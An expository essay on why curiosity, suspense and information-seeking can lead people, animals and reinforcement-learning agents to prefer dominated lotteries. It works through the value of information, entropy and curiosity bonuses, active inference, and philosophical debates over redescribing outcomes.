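People who enjoy suspense choose dominated lotteries because they like not knowing the result, while curious people may choose them to learn something. If what they learn improves their later choices, curious people may lose nothing overall. But some agents value information or randomness even when they can't use it, and they can end up with a dominated lottery over everything they receive.

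### A ten-round example

Suppose an agent plays ten rounds, choosing one of two slot machine arms each time, and cares only about her total winnings. Arm A pays $1 with a known probability of 0.5 in each round. Arm B either pays $1 in every round, with probability 0.4, or never pays.

In the first round, A gives her a 0.5 chance of a dollar and B gives her a 0.4 chance, so A stochastically dominates B. If she plays A throughout, she wins $5 on average. But she could try B once, stay with it if it pays, and switch to A for the other nine rounds if it doesn't. This plan wins

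0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (9 × 0.5) = 6.7

dollars on average. The table compares the two plans by total winnings.

| Total of at least | Chance if she always plays A | Chance if she tries B first |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.9990 | 0.9988 |
| $2 | 0.9893 | 0.9883 |
| $3 | 0.9453 | 0.9461 |
| $5 | 0.623 | 0.700 |
| $8 | 0.055 | 0.412 |
| $10 | 0.001 | 0.400 |

Neither plan dominates the other. If she always plays A, she ends up with nothing only if A fails ten times, a chance of 1 in 1,024. If she tries B first, she ends up with nothing if B is a dud and A then fails nine times, a chance of about 1 in 853. Someone who needs a dollar or two should therefore stay with A, while someone who needs $3 or more should try B.

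No other plan dominates trying B first either, because a dominating plan would have a higher average payoff and none does. A's results give no information about B, so the only choice is when to try B. Each round of delay replaces a round worth 70 cents on average (a dollar if B is good, 50 cents if it is a dud) with one worth 50 cents.

Useful exploration can therefore violate dominance over a single round's payoff without violating it over whole plans. An agent who applied dominance separately to each round would never try B, and would give up $1.70 on average. An agent who maximises the expected utility of her total winnings can try B without ever choosing a dominated plan.

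### What information is worth

The value of information is the gain in expected utility from being able to use what one has learned in later choices. In the example, utility is money. Trying B costs 10 cents on average in the first round, and it raises the average for each of the nine remaining rounds from 50 to 70 cents, a gain of $1.80. Adding this gain to B's immediate payoff as an exploration bonus gives B a score of 0.4 + 1.8 = 2.2, compared with 0.5 for A.

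The bonus shrinks as the game goes on. With two rounds left, trying B for the first time still costs 10 cents now and gains 20 cents later. In the last round the bonus is zero because she has no later choice to improve, so she should take A.

*Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) uses Ronald Howard's 1966 definition of the value of information as the amount a decision maker would pay a clairvoyant to resolve her uncertainty. If a clairvoyant told the agent about B before the first round, she would win 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = $7 on average, so she should pay up to $2 for the information. Trying B gains her $1.70 of that $2. The other 30 cents is the average cost of spending a round on a possible dud.

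For an expected-utility agent, free information never has negative value. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) gives a short proof and describes the result as a simple case of a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. Take any action that is available now. Its expected value today is the average of the values it might have after the agent has learned more. If she waits and then picks the best action for each thing she might learn, she does at least as well each time as she would by taking the original action. Since this holds for every action, it holds for the one that looks best today. In symbols,

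E[max Q(a)] ≥ max E[Q(a)]

where Q(a) is the value of action a given the new information, and each maximum is over actions. If nothing she might learn would change her choice, the two sides are equal and the information is worthless.

An agent sometimes explores one option to learn about another. *Exploration Is Not What It Seeks* (He, 2025) describes people who interview for jobs they expect to turn down, because the comparison shows them how much they like their current job. Suppose a woman's current job is worth 10 to her on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and another job is worth exactly 9. Without more information, she would stay. If an interview would reveal the true value of her current job, she would leave whenever that value was below 9, which happens about 31% of the time. The interview is worth about 0.40 to her under the paper's formula.

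He calls this the catalytic value of exploration and uses it to explain why people search a great deal and rarely switch. The explanation is limited because all the value comes from the cases in which the searcher would switch, so a search that almost never leads to a switch is usually worth little. In He's own theorem, the chance of switching approaches one half as the uncertainty about the present option grows.

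### Why noise lowers the bonus

Being unsure about an option is a reason to try it only if trying it would reveal something about later rounds. Suppose an arm C pays $1 with a known probability of 0.4 in every round, independently. In the first round, B and C are the same lottery, so they have the same variance. But a trial of C reveals nothing about later rounds, whereas one trial of B reveals how it will behave for the rest of the game. C therefore has an exploration bonus of zero, and the total from playing A throughout stochastically dominates the total from playing C throughout.

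Most real options are somewhere between B and C. Suppose an agent can take a sure 0 or try an arm whose true average payoff is unknown but drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each payoff is the true average plus random noise. After one trial she chooses once more, and then the game ends. The noisier the payoffs, the less she learns about the true average from one trial.

| Variance of the noise | Variance of the first payoff | Value of the information from one trial |
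|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 9 | 0.13 |

Noise makes the payoff less predictable and the trial less useful. With each row, the arm would appeal more to an agent who liked suspense and less to one who wanted to learn.

*Not all uncertainty is alike* (Piray, May 2026) proves a general version of this result. Each arm in the model has a hidden value that drifts over time, and each payoff equals that value plus normally distributed noise. To measure an arm's worth, Piray imagines an agent who can keep playing it or retire for good on a fixed salary. The lowest salary at which she would retire immediately equals her current estimate of the arm's value plus an exploration bonus. Piray proves that this bonus never rises as the noise increases if everything else is held fixed, including her current uncertainty about the arm.

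To prove this, Piray compares two agents who play arms with the same hidden value, one with clean observations and one with noisy ones. The first agent could add noise to her own observations and then follow any rule that the second could follow. She may also have better strategies, because the second agent cannot remove the noise. Her bonus is therefore at least as large.

Piray also proves that the bonus never falls as the hidden value drifts faster, since the agent always has more to learn about a changing arm. Yao had already proved the result about noise for arms that do not drift. Many standard methods for balancing exploration against immediate reward instead explore more whenever uncertainty is greater, whatever its source.

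The theorem concerns one arm at a time. If arms drift even when nobody is playing them, choosing the arm with the highest index may no longer be the best policy. But the theorem still provides a test, because a bonus that rises when only the noise increases must include something besides the value of information.

### Information that cannot be used

Some animals accept a lower chance of food to get information that cannot affect what they do. *On the value of advanced information about delayed rewards* describes a typical experiment, in which a hungry animal chooses between two options. One gives food 20% of the time, and a signal immediately shows whether food will come. The other gives food 50% of the time, but its signals don't show whether food will come. With either option, the animal waits ten seconds for the result and cannot change it.

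The second option stochastically dominates the first in terms of food, but pigeons, starlings, rats, rhesus macaques and human gamblers have preferred the first in experiments of this kind. According to the review *To know or not to know?*, pigeons and starlings prefer the first option even when it is five times less profitable.

Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, found that starlings strongly preferred the worse option if the signal came just after their choice, but not if it came just before the outcome. They suggest this is because early news is usually useful in the wild. For example, a predator that knows its prey has escaped can give up the chase and look for other prey.

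Using the numbers from the typical experiment, suppose an animal could leave as soon as it saw the bad signal and needed one second to find the next opportunity. The informative option would take an average of 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 seconds per attempt and yield about four meals a minute. The other option would take 11 seconds per attempt and yield about 2.7, so a preference for early signals would get the animal more food. This may explain where the preference comes from, but in the laboratory the animal has to wait even after the bad signal, and the same preference leads it to choose a dominated option.

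People also pay for information they cannot use. *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty* contrasts this behaviour with the traditional theory, which says a person should consult a clairvoyant about share prices only if she expects to earn more from the answer than it costs. In experiments reviewed in *Non-instrumental information seeking is resistant to acute stress*, participants gave up substantial parts of their winnings, paid small sums, made physical efforts and even endured pain to learn early how much they had won in lotteries whose results were already fixed. Giving up money for this information leaves them with a dominated monetary lottery.

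### Bonuses for random behaviour

Engineers sometimes build similar preferences into machines. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) points out that common learning algorithms do not account for the value of information. Designers therefore add bonuses for behaviour they expect to be informative, such as trying a wide range of actions.

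One common choice is an entropy bonus. The entropy of a set of probabilities p₁, …, pₙ is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)

The agent maximises its expected reward plus a bonus of α times the entropy of its choice. The entropy is zero when one action is certain and largest when all actions are equally likely. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) derives the optimal policy, which chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(r/α), where r is the action's reward.

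Suppose one action pays 1, another pays 0, and α is 1. If the agent takes the better action with probability p, its score is

p − p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The slope of this expression is 1 − ln[p/(1 − p)], which is zero when the odds of taking the better action are e to 1, or about 2.72 to 1. The agent therefore takes the worse action with probability 1/(1 + e), about 27% of the time. Its score is 1.31, compared with 1 for always taking the better action, but its expected reward is 0.73. A sure reward of 1 was available, so the agent has chosen a dominated lottery over rewards. It learns nothing by taking the worse action, because it already knows the reward from each.

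This happens for any positive α. At α = 0.5 the agent takes the worse action about 12% of the time, and at α = 0.1 about once in 22,000 choices. The slope of the entropy becomes infinite as p approaches 1, so a small enough departure from certainty always raises the entropy term by more than it lowers expected reward. A taste for surprise measured by squared error has a finite slope there, so the sports fan with a weak taste for suspense still wants a certain win.

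Another difference is that higher stakes make the agent err less often, while the bettor whose suspense depends on squared error makes more deliberate mistakes when the prizes grow. With rewards of 10 and 0 and α = 1, the agent again errs only once in 22,000 choices, because multiplying the rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing α by ten.

When an agent makes several choices in a row, an entropy bonus can make it usually choose the wrong course. In an example from *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025), the agent picks two numbers from −1 to 1, one after the other. The first number puts it on a good branch or a bad one, depending on which half of the range the number is in. On the good branch, the agent earns 1 if the second number is between −0.1 and 0.1, and −20 otherwise. On the bad branch, it earns −1 whatever the second number is.

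With α = 1, and ignoring the slight discount on later rewards, the best policy under the entropy bonus takes the bad branch about 57% of the time. On that branch, the agent can spread its second choice over the whole range, which is ten times as wide as the safe band on the good branch. The wider range adds ln 10, or about 2.3, in entropy, which outweighs the good branch's extra reward of 2. An agent without the bonus could get a reward of 1 for certain.

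Zhang and colleagues trained two algorithms on the problem. Soft Actor-Critic, which maximises entropy as well as reward, centred its first choice on the bad half, while Proximal Policy Optimization found the good half. They stress that more training would not help, because the entropy bonus itself rewards the mistake. They don't reject entropy bonuses in general, since random behaviour can help an agent explore and make it more robust. The problem arises in tasks that need precise actions. In their experiments, Soft Actor-Critic failed to learn one such task, flying a quadrotor with realistic dynamics.

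### Expected free energy

Active inference, a theory of behaviour that originated in neuroscience, builds the desire for information into its account of choice. An active inference agent has a probability distribution over the observations it might make, which represents its preferences, so that preferred observations have higher probabilities. It chooses actions to minimise a quantity called expected free energy. In its most common form, minimising this quantity means maximising

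(expected log preference) + (expected information gain)

The first term is the goal value, and the logarithm of the preference probability has the same role as reward or utility. The second is the information value, which is how much the agent expects the observation to change its beliefs about the world. This change is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues, 2024) associates the second term with the question "what would happen if I did that?"

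Another way of dividing the formula separates the value of learning about the present state of the world from the value of learning about the rules that govern it. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (de Vries, Nuijten and colleagues, 2025) shows how the agent behaves when parts of the formula are removed. Without the information terms, the agent only tries to bring about the states it prefers. If the goal term is removed instead, it behaves like a scientist designing the most informative experiment, regardless of what it earns.

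*Active inference and epistemic value* (Friston, Rigoli and colleagues, 2015) argues that this combination resolves the conflict between exploring and exploiting. The agent seeks information until there is none left to gain and then pursues its goals. It would do this in the ten-round example if each dollar added 1 to the goal value. Trying B would reveal whether B is good, which yields −0.4 ln 0.4 − 0.6 ln 0.6 = 0.67 units of information. In the first round B scores 0.4 + 0.67 = 1.07 and A scores 0.5, so the agent tries B. It then has nothing left to learn, so it keeps the better arm and wins $6.70 on average, as much as any plan can.

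If the game has only one round, however, the scores don't change and the agent still chooses B. It has no later choice to improve, so it has given up a 0.5 chance of winning its only dollar for a 0.4 chance. Information gain measures how much the agent learns, but not what it can do with the knowledge.

Designers can reduce the weight of the information term by making the preferences sharper. In the one-round game, the agent chooses A once the bonus for trying B falls below 0.1. But if it plans as though it would learn nothing in the future, as standard active inference agents do, it also stops trying B in the ten-round game, because B is 0.1 worse than A in the first round and the bonus is too small to make up the difference. No fixed weight gives the right choice in both games. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) proves a related general result, that in the limit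 of infinitely sharp preferences, standard active inference maximises reward one step ahead but not further.

Wei compared expected free energy with the Bayes-optimal policy, the plan that earns the most on average when the agent takes account of everything it might learn along the way. In the ten-round game, that policy is to try B first. Wei starts with an agent that updates its beliefs after each observation but always plans as though it would learn nothing more. A standard active inference agent plans in the same way, and the information bonus partly makes up for ignoring future learning.

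Wei's main theorem puts upper limits on how much each agent loses compared with the Bayes-optimal policy. The two limits differ in the part that depends on information gain, I.

| Agent | Part of the limit due to information |
|---|---|
| Ignores future learning | KγRI/(1 − γ)² |
| Ignores future learning but has the information bonus | KγRI/(1 − γ)² − KI/(1 − γ) |

Here R is the largest reward, γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later step, and K is a constant. The bonus lowers the limit, but usually not by much. If R is 1, the bonus removes about 11% of the information part when γ is 0.9 and about 1% when γ is 0.99.

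A smaller upper limit on the loss does not prove that the loss itself is smaller, and the theorem needs strong assumptions. The bonus must not make the agent's choices worse in a certain average sense, and rewards must outweigh information enough to keep the agent from being "distracted". Every step must also offer at least 2 units of information. The ten-round game offers 0.67 units in total, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Wei describes the limits as conservative and the setting as pessimistic, since in many problems the agent soon learns what it needs.

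In sophisticated inference, a newer version of active inference, the agent does plan for its own future learning. Its goal value already includes the value of information, so adding information gain counts some of that value twice. Wei warns that such an agent may collect too much information unless its preferences are sharp enough.

### Attraction to pure noise

A cruder kind of artificial curiosity gives an agent a bonus equal to its error in predicting its next observation. As the agent learns to predict something, the bonus shrinks and the agent moves on, but pure noise stays unpredictable, so the bonus never runs out. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after the standard example of a television that shows random pictures. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) distinguishes a television that is already on from one that the agent can switch on with a remote control.

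*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the relation that explains the problem. An agent's total uncertainty about its next observation is the sum of two parts:

(uncertainty that would remain if it knew the hidden state) + (information gain about the hidden state)

A prediction-error bonus rewards both noise and information gain, though only information gain involves learning. All 0.67 units are information gain for arm B in the first round, but noise for arm C, whose 0.4 chance of a reward is already known.

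In the ten-round game, a bonus for prediction error can prevent the exploration it was meant to encourage. Here the error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what happened, so the expected error equals the entropy. With a bonus of weight 1, the scores for one round are as follows.

| Bonus | Arm A | Untested B | B, once known to be good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
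| Prediction error | 1.19 | 1.07 | 1.00 |
| Information gain | 0.50 | 1.07 | 1.00 |
| Value of information, in round one | 0.50 | 2.20 | 1.00 |

An agent with the prediction-error bonus that looks one round ahead always plays A, because A is a fair coin and no option with two outcomes is harder to predict. It therefore never learns whether B is good. Even if someone told it that B would pay a dollar every time, it would still prefer A's half chance of a dollar.

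The noise need not affect the payoff. If a television shows one of a thousand equally likely pictures, the expected prediction error is ln 1,000, or about 6.9, per picture. An agent with a weight of only 0.2 on prediction error scores 1.38 for each round of watching, so it would watch for no pay rather than earn a certain dollar. Unlike the man who prefers gambling to a sure dollar, this agent has no chance of winning one.

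*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both the noisy-TV problem and an early remedy to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested for it by putting a noisy television in a virtual maze. The television drastically slowed down agents that received a bonus for prediction error, although some eventually learned to reach the goal consistently.

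Schmidhuber proposed rewarding the agent for improving its predictions instead of for prediction error. In principle, this keeps noise from attracting the agent indefinitely, but improvement is hard to measure. The experiments in *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) used an environment with both random and predictable cells. An agent given a bonus for raw error stopped improving its model of the environment because it spent too much time on the random cells. Measuring improvement from one update to the next was also unreliable, because a single update could greatly reduce the error on a random cell by luck.

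Rewarding information gain directly handles the noisy-television problem better, but it can still reward learning useless facts. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a fair die whose face the agent counts as part of the state, so that each throw yields ln 6 (about 1.8) nats of information. An agent whose information bonus has weight 1 would rather throw the die for no money than accept a sure dollar.

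Lidayan and colleagues explain why the value of information avoids this trap. They define it as how much more the best policy can earn because of what the agent has seen. The agent can learn any number of facts from a television or a die, but those facts have no value if none of them helps it earn more. Searching an empty part of a maze does have value, because the agent can then concentrate on the rest.

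### Bonuses that leave the best plan unchanged

A designer may still want a simple bonus, because the value of information is usually too hard to compute. Lidayan and colleagues show how to give one without changing which behaviour is best. Choose a number φ that measures how much the agent has discovered, such as how many different places it has visited. Then make the bonus at each step equal to

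γφ(now) − φ(one step earlier)

where γ is again the discount factor. When the agent finds somewhere new, φ rises and it receives a bonus. While φ stays the same, it pays a small charge, because γ is less than 1. If we discount these amounts and add them up over T steps, everything cancels except the first and last terms, leaving γᵀφ(end) − φ(start). As long as φ is bounded, the first term shrinks towards zero over time, and the second is the same whatever the agent does. A discovery therefore brings an early reward that later charges cancel. The agent has an incentive to look around while it is learning, but the bonus gives it no lasting reason to choose a dominated option. For ordinary reinforcement learning, Lidayan and colleagues prove that the agent's final behaviour is safe from distortion if φ is bounded and never falls.

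### Which rewards lead to exploration

In October 2026, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett asked in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* how much an agent learns if it maximises such bonuses perfectly. They imagine a machine with an alarm that rings either once, after an unknown delay, or never. When the machine starts, the agent must choose one of two permanent modes. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then turns off the display. Play doesn't reveal this, but keeps the display on, showing random colours and digits that the agent can partly control. In both modes, the agent can hear the alarm if it rings.

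Inspection is more informative than play. An agent that inspects can simulate the display, which follows a known random rule, but an agent that plays cannot recover the answer, because no matter how long the alarm has been silent, it might still ring later. Yet bonuses for prediction error always favour play. A bonus for rarely seen observations also favours play if the agent collects it for long enough, as does empowerment, a bonus for having influence over future observations.

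Information gain favours inspection if the agent discounts later rewards at all. Without discounting, all policies tie at 2 bits. An agent that skips inspection gradually becomes sure of the answer by listening, so its total information gain approaches the same amount even though it can never rule out a late alarm. Viteri and colleagues prove that this problem cannot arise if there are only finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each some probability. Total information gain is then always higher for a policy that explores strictly better.

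Rewarding changes in belief can fail in a different way, by favoring an action that reveals less. Suppose one action reveals four random bits at once, and another reveals only three of them, one at a time. If the bonus is the total absolute change in the probabilities of the sixteen possibilities, the first action earns 1.875 and the second earns 3, because the three successive changes add up to more than the single large one. Information gain ranks the actions correctly, giving 4 bits for the first and 3 for the second.

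Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that always rewards better exploration, but they prove that no algorithm can calculate such scores in general. Their results assume an agent that already maximises its bonus, so they don't show which bonus works best while the agent is still learning.

They call a policy "strictly dominated" when another policy's records could be used to reproduce anything its own records might contain, but not the reverse. This compares the evidence the two policies collect, not their payoffs. In the ten-round game, always playing A is strictly dominated because an agent that has tried B can simulate a fair coin, while one that has played only A cannot tell whether B is good. Yet neither always playing A nor trying B stochastically dominates the other. A policy can even be dominant in one sense and dominated in the other. If the alarm machine paid a dollar for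 choosing play and nothing for choosing inspection, play would stochastically dominate inspection but still be strictly dominated as a way of gathering evidence.

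## Whether surprise and learning belong in the description of the outcome

The sports fan who prefers a 75% chance of winning to a certain win can deny that she violates dominance. She likes winning a tense match better than a win she was sure of, so the two matches offer her different outcomes. Someone who gives up money to hear a lottery result early can say that her outcome includes the early news as well as the money. If outcomes include everything these people care about, the option they choose may not be dominated.

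### What the fan would have to value

Suppose we describe each outcome as the result paired with the chance of winning that came before it. If the fan has a utility for every such pair and maximises expected utility, she never chooses a dominated lottery over pairs, because no expected-utility agent does.

But her preferences between matches do not determine those utilities. In the forecaster model with g = 1, she values the 75% match at 1.25 and a certain win at 1. The 1.25 could include the value of the surprise each result causes. On a scale where a win is 1 and a loss is −1, the best forecast is 0.5. Each result adds the square of its distance from that forecast, so a win adds 0.25 and a loss adds 2.25. Alternatively, she may enjoy the tension before the result, which adds 0.75 whoever wins.

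| Fuller outcome | Utility if she enjoys the surprise of the result | Utility if she enjoys the tension beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Win that had a 75% chance | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| Loss when a win had a 75% chance | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| Win that was certain | 1 | 1 |

If she enjoys the surprise, a match her team has a 75% chance of winning is worth 1.25 to her however it ends. The match then dominates the certain win, so dominance requires her to choose it, even though that choice seemed to violate dominance. But this also means she is exactly as happy with defeat as with victory. If her team had a 90% chance, she would even prefer defeat, worth 2.24 to her, to victory, worth 1.04.

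If the fan enjoys the tension, she still wants her team to win, and neither match dominates the other. This account better fits a fan who groans when the other side scores. We cannot tell from her choices between matches which account is true, because each match has the same total value under both.

### Megiddo's fixed point

In *Reexamination of Allais' Paradox, Prospect Theory, and Expected Utility Theory*, an IBM research report, Megiddo (2011) defends the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions by including surprise and regret in outcomes. In one example, a player can quit with nothing or have a coin tossed. After the toss, but before seeing the result, he can quit with nothing or bet $100 on heads. If he quits then, he feels regret on learning that the coin landed heads, or relief on learning that it landed tails. If he quits at the start, he never finds out what he missed. Megiddo concludes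 that these are three different outcomes, although each pays zero.

Megiddo applies the same idea to a version of Allais's menus. Kahneman and Tversky reported that 82% of people took a sure $2,400 over a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet 83% preferred a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. On Megiddo's account, winning nothing is much more disappointing when it had a 1% chance than when it had a 67% chance, so its utility can differ between the two menus.

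This makes the valuation circular. How pleased someone is with a prize depends on what the lottery was worth to her, and the lottery's worth depends on how pleased she would be with each prize. Megiddo looks for a value that makes the two agree. Let u be the sure sum that is worth as much to her as the lottery. A prize m with probability p gets an adjusted value v(m, u, p), which is above m if the prize beats u and below m if it falls short. The less likely the prize, the larger the adjustment. Then u must satisfy

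U(u) = p₁U(v(m₁, u, p₁)) + … + pₙU(v(mₙ, u, pₙ))

where U is her utility for sure sums. As u rises, the left side rises and the right side falls, so the two sides cannot meet more than once.

Megiddo suggests one formula in which a prize m above u has the adjusted value m + α(m − u)/(1 + p), and a prize of zero stays at zero. If α is 1 and U is linear, an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth $62.50 to her, because she has a 50% chance of a win that feels like $125.

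Splitting the winning half into a quarter chance of $100 and a quarter chance of $99 makes the lottery dominated, but the formula puts its value at about $63.96. Each prize is less likely than the original one, so each gets a larger bonus for surprise. Weighting each probability separately caused the same fault in the original version of prospect theory.

Megiddo's reply would remove the violation by treating $100 won with a 25% chance as a different prize from $100 won with a 50% chance. But someone holding the split lottery still wins half the time and has no reason to be more surprised by winning than if the lottery were not split, so the fuller description treats a quirk of the formula as a preference. Megiddo offers the formula only as an example, and a better measure of surprise could avoid the problem, but the reply gives no reason to look for one.

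### Pettigrew's defence of orthodox theory

Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can. Buchak's agents give a result more or less weight according to its rank within the option. Pettigrew instead builds this weighting into the utilities of outcomes, by describing each outcome as a result together with the option that produced it.

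In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak explains the method and replies to it. The method divides the amount that a result contributes to the option's value in her theory by the result's probability, which gives the utility of the fuller outcome. Multiplying by the probability again restores the contribution, so the expected utility of the fuller outcomes equals the option's value in her theory.

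A gamble might offer a 0.3 chance of utility 3, a 0.3 chance of utility 5 and a 0.4 chance of utility 6. With the risk function r(p) = p², Buchak's formula weights these utilities by 0.51, 0.33 and 0.16, for a total of 4.14. Dividing each weighted utility by its probability gives fuller utilities of 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4, whose probability-weighted average is also 4.14.

The best result now has the lowest utility. Buchak allows that this may be tolerable, since these utilities do not represent which result the agent would prefer to have for certain. She is more worried about the zero point. Utilities have no natural zero, so subtracting the same amount from all of them should make no difference. Doing so leaves the agent's preferences between options unchanged but reorders the fuller outcomes.

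| Original utilities | Utilities of the fuller outcomes | Order, from highest to lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 6 | 5.1, 5.5, 2.4 | Middle, worst, best |
| 0, 2, 3 | 0, 2.2, 1.2 | Middle, best, worst |
| −2, 0, 1 | −3.4, 0, 0.4 | Best, middle, worst |

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to apply dominance to the fuller outcomes, because dominance depends only on their order. The utilities suggested for the fan do not have this problem, because they add surprise to the value of the result instead of multiplying that value by a weight. Moving the zero therefore shifts all these utilities equally.

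Pettigrew also argues that values should be expected utilities. He treats an option's value as an estimate of how much the option will turn out to be worth. Suppose one bet pays 100 on heads, another pays 100 on tails, and not betting gives a sure 50. An expected-utility agent values all three at 50, while Buchak's agent values the bets at 25 each. However the coin lands, one bet pays 100 and the other nothing, so the expected-utility agent's squared errors add up to 5,000 and the other agent's to 6,250. Buchak answers that this shows her agent's estimates are dominated, but not that the agent will choose a dominated option.

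By Pettigrew's standard, the fan's value of 1.25 for the 75% match is a poor estimate if the match can only turn out to be worth 1 or −1, but it is exactly right if she enjoys the surprise of the result and that enjoyment counts. So a follower of Pettigrew who thinks the fan is rational has good reason to include the enjoyment in the description of the outcome. Pettigrew's own target is Buchak's theory, whose agents respect dominance over results, so this defence extends his strategy to an agent who violates it.

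### A description to fit any choice

If an outcome may include the whole lottery it came from, any consistent ranking of lotteries can be made to satisfy dominance by giving every outcome of a lottery the score that the agent gives the lottery itself. For example, an agent who weights each probability by its square root scores an even chance of 100 or 99 at 140.7 and prefers it to a sure 100. We could suppose that either prize from that gamble is worth 140.7 to her, and her choice would then satisfy dominance. But she prefers the gamble because her weights add up to more than 1, not because she enjoys it.

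Diecidue and colleagues show that an unrestricted cost of gambling can accommodate even intransitive preferences. Let W be the ordinary value of an option, and suppose a person weakly prefers a sure x to a gamble P whenever

W(x) ≥ W(P) − C(x, P)

where C is the cost of gambling, or the pleasure of it if C is negative. If she prefers the sure outcome, set C equal to W(P) − W(x) + 1. If she prefers the gamble, set it equal to W(P) − W(x) − 1. If she is indifferent, set it equal to W(P) − W(x). The rule now gives the right answer for every pair, whatever she chooses.

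Suppose she prefers a sure $10 to an even chance of $5 or $15, prefers that gamble to a sure $11, and prefers $11 to $10. If W is the average payoff, the gamble is worth 10. We can then explain her cycle, but only by choosing amounts to fit it, such as displeasure worth $1 from taking the gamble when the alternative is $10 and pleasure worth $2 when the alternative is $11.

If the utility she gets from gambling depends only on the gamble, her preferences are transitive. But Diecidue and colleagues point out that the model can still fit almost any transitive preferences. Saying that she enjoys gambling therefore explains very little without a theory of how much she enjoys each gamble.

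The formula for the fan does imply a prediction that an observer could check. If her favourite chance of winning is 75%, g must be 1, and she must be indifferent between an even match and a certain win. But this prediction comes from the theory of surprise, and the rule that she must respect dominance over fuller outcomes adds nothing to it.

Unlimited redescription also makes it impossible to work out what people believe. Someone who would rather win $100 if it rains than win $100 if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely. That inference fails if $100 from a bet on rain may be a better prize than $100 from a bet on snow. Buchak warns that, without limits on redescription, we could attribute any probabilities to the agent.

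### Outcomes that cannot occur together

Surprise depends on the whole lottery, so the fan cannot get the outcome "a win that had a 75% chance" with certainty or with probability 0.5. Yet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions apply to every lottery over the outcomes, including these impossible ones. Megiddo admits this, calls such lotteries "counterfactual", and notes that the agent's utilities may no longer be unique if the conditions cover only the possible lotteries.

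That is what happened with the fan. A guaranteed "win that had a 75% chance" would be worth 1.25 to her if she enjoys the surprise and 1.75 if she enjoys the tension. A choice involving such a win could reveal which account is correct, but no real match offers one.

The idea still makes some sense. She could ask someone to fix the match and then forget that she had asked. She would watch as nervously as usual, and her team would be sure to win. A fan who enjoys tension should welcome this arrangement. But few people can forget on purpose, so a theory of rational choice that relies on such cases relies on preferences that almost nobody could act on.

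Dominance requires fewer impossible lotteries than the full set of conditions does. The rearrangement argument swaps prizes between equally likely states. Each prize keeps the same probability, and therefore the same surprise, so the swapped lottery is possible, although the swap can change what the agent would regret. The fan can thus accept the argument for dominance over fuller outcomes, even if she cannot use the usual derivation of expected utility.

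Learning is easier than surprise to include in the description of the outcome, at least if the agent values the knowledge itself. Someone who wants to know whether a slot machine pays can find out by playing it, or the casino can tell her, so the same knowledge can be combined with any prize, at any probability. But if she values the discovery, learning has the same problem as surprise, because she can't discover what she already knows. An active inference agent's bonus rewards discovery, since it measures the change in the agent's beliefs. The usefulness of information doesn't need to be added to the description, because its benefits already appear in the agent's later winnings.

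### Rules for telling outcomes apart

Some redescriptions of outcomes are clearly right. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) discusses a case from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a polite guest chooses first but never takes the largest slice of cake on offer. She takes the small slice when the other is medium, but takes the medium slice when a large one is added. Her choices look inconsistent if the outcome is only the slice she gets, but taking the medium slice is greedy in the first case and polite in the second.

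It is hard to include surprise and learning in the description of an outcome without allowing everything else in too. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa complained of a similar treatment of the Allais choices that "no longer is zero the same as zero".

The philosopher John Broome proposed that two outcomes are different if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. This gives sensible answers in the cases above. It seems rational to prefer a win after a close match to a walkover. It is hard to think of a reason to prefer $100 from a split lottery, where a similar prize was equally likely, to $100 from the original lottery.

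But the rule depends on what "rational" means. Baccelli and Mongin distinguish a thin sense, which requires only that a person's preferences be coherent, from a thick sense, which also requires her desires to be justifiable. The rule excludes very little in the thin sense, since a strange preference for prizes from split lotteries may be coherent. Using the thick sense requires deciding which desires are worth having, a question most decision theorists have tried to avoid.

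James Dreier also objects that an agent may not have the preference that would make her choice rational. Suppose two fans choose the 75% match, one because she likes a contest and the other because she misread the odds. Broome's rule allows the same fuller description for both, although the second fan made an error. On the rule that Buchak draws from Dreier's work, outcomes differ if and only if the agent actually has a preference between them. We would then have to ask each fan whether she would rather see a close win or an easy one.

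The fan can easily answer that question, but Baccelli and Mongin doubt that people facing the Allais menus could say whether they distinguish one zero from another as the theorist does. They still prefer the rule about actual preferences, and would use Broome's only where asking is impractical or unnecessary. A related rule, drawn from Philip Pettit's work, distinguishes outcomes by the properties the agent wants or wants to avoid. Baccelli and Mongin expect it to give the same results as the rule about actual preferences.

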